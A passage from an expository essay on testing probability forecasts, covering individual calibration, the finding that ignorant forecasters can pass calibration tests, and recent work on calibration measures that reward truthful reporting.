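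The procedure can also leave the final models disagreeing about a few people. Suppose the models agree to within 1 percentage point for 99 per cent of people, but Kasey is in the other 1 per cent. Roth and colleagues say they know nothing about his true probability. Because few people are in his position, however, it is practical for an institution to send such cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever forecast is better for the person.

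### Checking a forecast for every individual

A stronger test would require a forecaster to be calibrated for each individual case, not just for large groups. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, study this for quantities such as temperature. If a forecaster gives a value a 50 per cent chance of being below 20, that should be the true chance in that individual case, and the same should hold for every other percentage. A deterministic forecaster, who always gives the same forecast for the same information, can meet this standard only by stating the exact true distribution for each case.

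Zhao and colleagues prove that no test based on a finite amount of data can verify that a forecaster's distribution for each individual is correct, provided that no individual appears twice. Suppose a test sometimes passes a forecaster in a world where each individual's value is uncertain. Now imagine a second world in which somebody has already drawn each value at random from its distribution and fixed it. Each individual appears only once, so the data look the same in both worlds, and the test passes the forecaster equally often. But in the second world every value is certain, so all the forecaster's spread-out distributions are badly wrong.

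The result depends on individuals being unique. Physicists can still test a probability for tritium if they are willing to treat the atoms as alike. The result also doesn't rule out individual probabilities. Someone who believes in them can accept that Jolie had a true risk that nobody could ever check, but that risk can't be used to judge her doctors' forecast.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the forecaster use random numbers. For a trivial example, a forecaster could toss a coin every day to decide whether to state a median temperature of −100 °C or +100 °C. The coin guarantees that, each day, the actual temperature has a probability of one half of being below the stated median. To get useful forecasts, Zhao and colleagues also train their models to keep each forecast close to the actual value. But the guarantee still depends on the forecaster's randomness, and it disappears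 if the random forecasts are averaged.

### Probability as the output of a method

Höltgen treats every probability as the output of a method. He gives up the search for a true probability without reducing probabilities to personal beliefs. In his view, Jolie's doctors were entitled to call 87 per cent her risk, as long as they understood that the figure depended on their method. He doesn't think the reference class problem is a real problem, because people can choose whichever method they expect to be calibrated on the events that matter to them.

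This works well for a hospital that treats thousands of patients, since it can check its method's probabilities against the outcomes. It is less helpful to a woman who has to decide once whether to have surgery. Höltgen admits that calibration is a lot to hope for when someone makes only a few very important decisions, but he thinks a method's good record still has some value.

The choice of method matters more for some decisions than for others. With the invented figures, a woman could reasonably be told that her risk is 45, 60 or 87 per cent. If she would have surgery at any risk above 40 per cent, all three figures lead to the same choice. If her threshold is 70 per cent, only the 87 per cent figure would lead her to choose surgery, and she needs to ask her doctors why they put her in one class rather than another.

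## Can a forecaster pass the tests without knowledge or honesty?

A method's good record is a reason to trust its next probability only if an ignorant or dishonest forecaster couldn't easily have produced the same record. But both kinds of forecaster can produce records that look well calibrated.

### Weather that defeats a fixed rule

It might seem easy to expose an ignorant forecaster. Imagine a rainmaker, an opponent who controls the weather and wants to make her look bad. If she follows a fixed rule, which always gives the same forecast after the same past, he can work out each forecast in advance. Oakes used an opponent of this kind in 1985, who responds to a forecast of q by setting the chance of rain to

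- q + 1/2 if q is at most 1/2
- 1 − q if q is above 1/2.

After a forecast of 0.3 the chance of rain is 0.8, and after a forecast of 0.7 it is 0.3. The chance never equals the forecast, so if the forecaster keeps repeating a forecast, the frequency of rain after it settles at a different number. The difference can be small. For example, if she says 0.51 every day, it rains on 49 per cent of days. A harsher rainmaker makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so every forecast misses by at least 0.5.

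### Staying calibrated by choosing at random

A rainmaker who wants to spoil a forecaster's calibration has to know her forecast before he chooses the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who partly randomises can stay calibrated whatever weather he chooses, even if he knows her procedure and all her past forecasts. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

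Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a procedure simple enough to do by hand. The forecaster uses only the probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each probability she keeps a surplus, which is the actual number of wet days on which she gave that forecast minus the number implied by the forecast. Suppose she has said 0.6 on 20 days, which implies 12 wet days, and 13 were wet. The surplus for 0.6 is +1. She has also said 0.7 on 20 days, which implies 14 wet days, and 11 were wet, so the surplus for 0.7 is −3.

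If any forecast has a surplus of exactly zero, she uses it. Otherwise she finds two neighbours like these, with a positive surplus at the lower one and a negative surplus at the higher one. She chooses between them at random, using the chances that make the surpluses balance. Here she says 0.6 with probability 0.75 and 0.7 with probability 0.25, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. (Such a pair always exists, because the surplus at 0 can't be negative and the surplus at 1 can't be positive.)

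To see why this works, square the surpluses and add them up. The table shows how much the next day changes the total.

| Next day | If she says 0.6 | If she says 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.96 | −1.71 | +0.29 |
| Dry | −0.84 | +4.69 | +0.54 |

On average the total grows slowly, whatever the weather, so the surpluses stay small compared with the number of days. By contrast, if she said 0.5 every day and it always rained, her surplus after n days would be n/2, and its square n²/4. The procedure's surpluses don't vanish completely, because neighbouring forecasts are some distance apart. With steps of 0.1, a slight variant of the procedure brings the long-run average gap between forecast and frequency down to 0.05.

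The rainmaker mustn't learn the result of the random choice. If he knew that she was about to say 0.6, he could send rain and increase the surplus there, and if she was about to say 0.7, he could keep the day dry. But she doesn't have to hide much. Foster's 1999 paper *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* points out that choosing between two very close forecasts conceals only the last digit.

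Even that is unnecessary if the critic pools similar forecasts. Suppose a forecaster facing the harsh rainmaker alternates between 0.49 and 0.51. It rains after every 0.49 and never after 0.51, so she looks badly calibrated if the critic treats these as separate groups. Taken together, the forecasts average 0.5, and it rains half the time. Foster and Hart prove that when the pooling changes smoothly with the forecast, a fixed rule can stay calibrated even if the rainmaker hears each forecast before choosing the weather.

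A forecaster can use these procedures without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting", because the forecaster only balances her past errors. They suggest that we shouldn't be surprised when forecasters are calibrated, given how easy it is. FiveThirtyEight, for example, gave about 108,000 events a probability of around 10 per cent, and 9 per cent of them happened. Foster and Hart don't accuse FiveThirtyEight of balancing its errors, but they think it would be interesting to check whether forecasters' new errors tend to offset their old ones.

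The procedure can't supply refinement. If it rains on 30 per cent of days and the ignorant forecaster can't tell which, she can stay calibrated only by saying something close to 0.3 nearly every day. A meteorologist who can tell which days are more likely to be rainy will get a better Brier score. *Calibeating* therefore recommends using the Brier score, not calibration, to identify expertise.

### Why other tests have the same weakness

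Hart explains why a procedure like this has to exist, with an argument he first gave in 1995. Suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the probabilities behind any random choices he makes. Each day she can work out the probability of rain and round it to the nearest 10 per cent, so she says 0.7 whenever the probability is between 0.65 and 0.75. After enough days, luck should add no more than 0.05 to the rounding error, so it rains on between 60 and 80 per cent of the days when she says 0.7. She therefore has a good reply to each of his strategies.

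Having a good reply to each rainmaker doesn't usually guarantee that a single strategy works against all of them. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that it does in a game like this one, where each player has a finite number of strategies and can choose among them at random. So the forecaster has a random strategy that keeps her roughly calibrated against every rainmaker, including those she knows nothing about. A thousand days are enough to guarantee an expected average gap of at most 0.1.

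Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the argument far beyond calibration. Take any test that

- gives a verdict after a fixed number of days
- has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are.

He proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather has a random strategy with at least a 95 per cent chance of passing, whatever the weather does. If she knew the chances the rainmaker was using, she could state them and pass. The rainmaker gains nothing by choosing those chances at random, because a random choice between two sets of chances is equivalent to a single set that she could have stated. She therefore has a good reply to each of his strategies, and Ky Fan's later version of the minimax theorem implies that one random strategy works against them all.

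The theorem is easiest to see with a one-day test. Such a test could fail a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.05 or less and sees it rain, or 0.95 or more and sees a dry day. A forecaster who says 0.5 always passes. If the test failed a forecast of 0.5 on either outcome, it would often fail people for whom 0.5 was right. Spiegelhalter's test has a similar weakness over any number of days, because someone who always says 0.5 gets exactly the score she expects. The theorem still applies if we add tests to catch her, as long as a forecaster with the right probabilities reliably passes them all.

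De Finetti wouldn't have accepted the phrase "true probabilities", but the theorem can be stated without it. We can read the second condition as requiring every coherent forecaster to be at least 95 per cent sure of passing. That seems a reasonable requirement for a subjectivist to place on a test, and it is enough to allow a forecaster who knows nothing to pass.

Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem either. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests. If each known test reliably passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities, so does the random mixture of them, and the theorem applies to it.

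### Ways round the result, and what they cost

A proper scoring rule doesn't help by itself, because it has no natural pass mark. An average Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone could expect if every day had a 30 per cent chance of rain, but it is poor if a good meteorologist could have got 0.09. To tell which is the case, we need either knowledge of the weather or another forecaster to compare with.

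A tester can expose ignorance much more easily by comparing rival forecasters. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A meteorologist says 0.9 and 0.1 equally often, an ignorant forecaster always says 0.5, and both are calibrated. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a "cross-calibration" test, which groups the days by both people's forecasts. On the days when the meteorologist says 0.9 and the other says 0.5, it rains 90 per cent of the time, so the ignorant forecaster fails.

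According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes this test whatever the others do. But the test can't rank two forecasters who both pass or both fail. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) proposes using the likelihood ratio instead, as in the comparison between Carl and Dana. There are two other drawbacks. An ignorant forecaster who knows her rival's method and the rule for comparing them again faces a known test. And Foster and Vohra report a proof that when none of the forecasters knows the truth, each can still pass with false forecasts.

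Another option is to assume something about the weather. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) uses de Finetti's representation theorem to construct a test that ignorant forecasters can't manipulate if the outcomes are exchangeable. Tosses of a drawing pin might be exchangeable, but real weather has seasons and wet spells, so the order of the days matters. Such a test may fail people whose forecasts are right if its assumption is false. Nabil Al-Najjar and three colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the process allows a forecaster to learn enough by some date to predict long-run frequencies well. Their test requires her to name the date.

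The ignorant forecaster's strategy may also take too long to compute. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which some sequences of outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails if such a sequence occurs and she gave it a low probability. Someone who knows how the sequence arises can pass, but someone who doesn't would have to factor the number, and computer scientists think an efficient method for this is unlikely to exist. The test has little practical use, because outcomes such as rain don't encode numbers and their factors, but it shows that passing may require a forecaster to do far more computation than the person testing her.

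Other tests examine the forecaster's whole method, including what she would have said after weather that never occurred. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni describe one that can fail her after a finite number of days but can never finally pass her. It eventually fails ignorant forecasters, but perhaps only after an enormous number of days. Most forecasters couldn't say what they would have forecast after every possible history. Shmaya proved that if a test may use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, an ignorant forecaster can match an expert on any Borel test, a very broad mathematical class, even with an infinite record.

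*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes. The question is whether informed forecasters would accept it and uninformed ones would refuse. Separating them this way isn't necessarily easier, since Olszewski and Sandroni had already shown that simple contracts have a related problem.

Of these options, I think comparing a forecaster with rivals is the most useful in practice. It needs no theory of the weather and uses forecasts that people already publish, but it can only rank the forecasters being compared.

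### Calibrated but dishonest

A knowledgeable forecaster may have reasons to hide what she knows. Suppose someone who rents out umbrellas knows that the chance of rain is 0.5 on half of all days and 0.1 on the rest. Her customers, like Höltgen's umbrella carrier, want an umbrella whenever the chance is above 0.25. If she is honest, they rent one on half the days. If she instead says 0.3 every day, they rent every day, and her forecasts are still perfectly calibrated because it rains on 30 per cent of days.

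*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) works out how far a forecaster can depart from honest forecasts and still pass a calibration test over a long record. She can merge days with different chances and state their average, but she can't make her forecasts more spread out than the honest ones. She can therefore pass while withholding what she knows, but not while claiming knowledge she doesn't have.

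She at least has umbrellas to rent. Some ways of measuring calibration reward dishonesty even when a forecaster cares about nothing except her score. The best-known measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the n forecasts by stated probability, find the frequency f in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_q/n) × |f − q|,

where n_q is the number of times she stated q. For Dawid's fourteen forecasts, the gaps weighted by group size add up to 2.3, so the ECE is 2.3/14, or about 0.16.

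Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example where an honest forecaster gets a much worse ECE than a dishonest one. The true probabilities of many independent events are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecaster knows them all. If she states them, no two forecasts are the same, so each group contains one event and its frequency is 0 or 1. Every gap between forecast and frequency is then at least 1/3, and the average is about 0.48. If she says 0.5 every time, there is one large group in which about half the events happen. With 10,000 events, her expected ECE is about 0.004. Always saying 0.51, which is slightly wrong, gives an ECE of only about 0.01.

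People usually deal with this by pooling similar forecasts. If we sort the 10,000 honest forecasts into ranges 0.1 wide, their expected ECE falls from 0.48 to about 0.008. This is still twice that of always forecasting 0.5, because observed frequencies vary more by chance in smaller groups.

The choice of ranges can also change which forecaster looks better. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a neural network that sorts pictures into 100 classes, using first 5 and then 2,000 ranges. The versions that predicted better tended to have lower calibration errors with one of these numbers and higher errors with the other.

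### Repairing an old record

When forecasts are made in sequence, a forecaster can also use easy cases to make up for earlier bad luck. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. In its simplest form, rain depends on a fair coin for the first 100 days, the next 100 days are certain to be dry, and the last 100 are certain to be wet. The forecaster knows all this, so an honest forecast is 0.5 for each day in the first block, 0 in the second and 1 in the third.

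Suppose that 56 of the first 100 days are wet. The honest forecaster's ECE is (100/300) × 0.06 = 0.02. A dishonest forecaster can also say 0.5 on 12 days that she knows will be dry. She has then said 0.5 on 112 days, of which exactly 56 were wet, so misreporting her belief on those 12 days brings her ECE down to 0. If fewer than half of the first 100 days had been wet, she would have said 0.5 on some of the days in the last block that she knew would be wet.

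The repair would have made her Brier score worse. Each false 0.5 adds 0.25 to her total, where an honest 0 adds nothing, so the repair adds 3 points and takes none away. Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster gets the lowest expected value by stating what she believes. The Brier score is truthful in this sense, since each day's honest forecast minimises that day's expected penalty and later forecasts can't change that penalty.

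But the Brier score isn't really a measure of calibration. A forecaster who says 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25 however long she continues, while one who says 0.2 for events that happen 10 per cent of the time is badly calibrated and gets a better score, 0.10. A calibration measure should shrink towards zero for the first forecaster as the record grows (completeness) and stay above zero for the second (soundness). It is difficult to combine both properties with truthfulness.

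### Hiding which errors will count

Haghtalab and colleagues found that all the measures in common use, apart from scores like Brier's, were far from truthful. For their own measure, they toss a coin for each day to decide whether it counts, calculate a calibration error from the days that do, and average this error over all the ways the coins could fall. To calculate the error, they give each forecast q a weight between −1 and 1 that can change only gradually with q, and choose the weights that make the weighted sum of x − q as large as possible.

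In the example with three blocks, the honest forecaster's errors total 6, and without the coins the 12 false forecasts would reduce this to 0. With the coins, the false forecasts rarely match the errors that are counted. Lying still lowers the average total, but only from about 3.3 to about 2.1. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that under this measure an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable.

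The measure is less useful to people who must act on the forecasts, because they may act at 0.51 and not at 0.49, while the gradual weights treat these forecasts as almost the same. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) looked for a measure that also limits how much such people can regret following the forecasts. They proved that any complete measure with this property must sometimes reward dishonesty heavily. In those cases, an honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to the number of forecasts, n, while a dishonest forecaster's grows only like √n. The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, which seems realistic for rain.

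### An exactly truthful measure for a batch

The forecaster can't repair earlier bad luck if she has to make all her forecasts before seeing any outcomes. For such a batch, Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is complete, sound and exactly truthful. Choose a cut-off t at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below t and the rest. Add up the errors q − x within each group, square the two totals, and add the squares. Dividing by n² and averaging over all values of t gives

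ATB = average over t of (1/n²) × [(Σ(q − x) for q < t)² + (Σ(q − x) for q ≥ t)²].

The letters stand for "averaged two-bin calibration error". To see why it is truthful, suppose that the events are independent and that the forecaster believes their probabilities are p. In any group, the number of events that happen has an expected value of Σp and a variance of Σp(1 − p). The expected square of the group's total error is therefore

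(Σ(q − p))² + Σp(1 − p).

The first part is zero if she is honest. The second part, which comes from luck, adds up over both groups to the sum of p(1 − p) for all the events, however she has divided them. She can move events between groups by changing her forecasts, but this doesn't reduce the total from luck. The standard squared error for pooled forecasts also divides each group's squared total by the number of forecasts in the group. The part from luck then shrinks if she puts everything into one big group, so she can get a better score by doing it.

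Seidenfeld's forecaster, who believed 0.9 for Monday and 0.1 for Tuesday, could halve her expected calibration penalty by saying 0.5 for both days. Under the new measure, her expected error is 0.18/4 = 0.045 whether she does this or reports her beliefs, because the two probabilities happen to average 0.5. If each day is instead equally likely to be a 0.9 day or a 0.1 day, always saying 0.5 raises her expected error to 0.125, while reporting her beliefs still gives 0.045. Hartline and colleagues prove that for random samples like this, honest forecasting has a lower expected error than any other policy.

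An honest forecaster's expected error is at most 1/(4n), so it approaches 0 as the batch grows. Two groups are enough to detect errors that would cancel in a single total. Suppose she says 0.3 and 0.7 equally often, but the events happen 20 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively. The errors cancel when both forecasts fall on the same side of the cut-off t, but not when t is between them, so the measure settles at 0.002 instead of 0.

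The proof depends on the events being independent. If two neighbouring towns always have the same weather, with an even chance of rain, an honest forecaster says 0.5 for both and expects an error of 0.25. If she instead says 0.25 for one and 0.75 for the other, the cut-off separates them half the time, and her expected error falls to about 0.20.

### Why no sequential measure can be exactly truthful

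That left open whether an exactly truthful measure could exist for forecasts made one after another. In August 2026, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful for such forecasts.

In their simplest example, rain depends on a fair coin for ten days and is certain for the next ten. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days will all be dry. If that happens, an honest forecaster will have said 0.5 on ten dry days and 1 on ten wet days, which gives her an ECE of 0.25. If she instead keeps saying 0.5 for the last ten days, it rains on exactly half of the twenty days and her ECE is 0. A forecaster who is honest except in this case therefore has a lower ECE, on average, than one who is always honest. With a longer version of the example, the same reasoning applies to any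 complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the days.

To cover measures that do depend on the order, the proof compares two kinds of record in which a fair coin always decides whether it rains. In the calibrated kind, every forecast is 0.5. In the miscalibrated kind, the forecast is 1 on every wet day and 0.5 on every dry day, so it never rains after a forecast of 0.5. If the records are long enough, a complete and sound measure must give the miscalibrated kind a higher expected error.

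We can turn the calibrated kind into the miscalibrated kind one day at a time, and the expected error has to rise at some step. That step changes only one day, and the change matters only if the day is wet, when the forecast goes from 0.5 to 1. So after some possible history, saying 0.5 on that wet day gives a lower expected error than saying 1. We can then describe weather that could produce this history and makes rain certain on that day. An honest forecaster would have to say 1, but she could lower her expected error by saying 0.5 after that history and being honest otherwise.

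The history may be extremely unlikely, so the reward for lying may be tiny. For 100 days, the proof guarantees only about 3 × 10⁻³² of the difference between the two kinds of record. Gokul and colleagues show that a measure can in fact come very close to being truthful. They start with an ordinary calibration error E, such as the one with gradual weights, calculated per forecast and without the coin tosses. They subtract an allowance for luck, count anything below zero as zero, and add a small share of the Brier score:

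max(E − a, 0) + a × (average Brier score).

The allowance a shrinks as the record grows. One permitted choice is n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts and about 0.03 for a million. In a long record, an honest forecaster's chance errors in calibration rarely exceed the allowance, so she has almost nothing to correct. Her score then depends mostly on the Brier part, for which honesty is already the best strategy. The ratio of her expected error to the lowest possible one approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. But the calibration part ignores any error smaller than the allowance, so with 10,000 forecasts it could miss a forecaster whose probabilities are all too high by 0.05.
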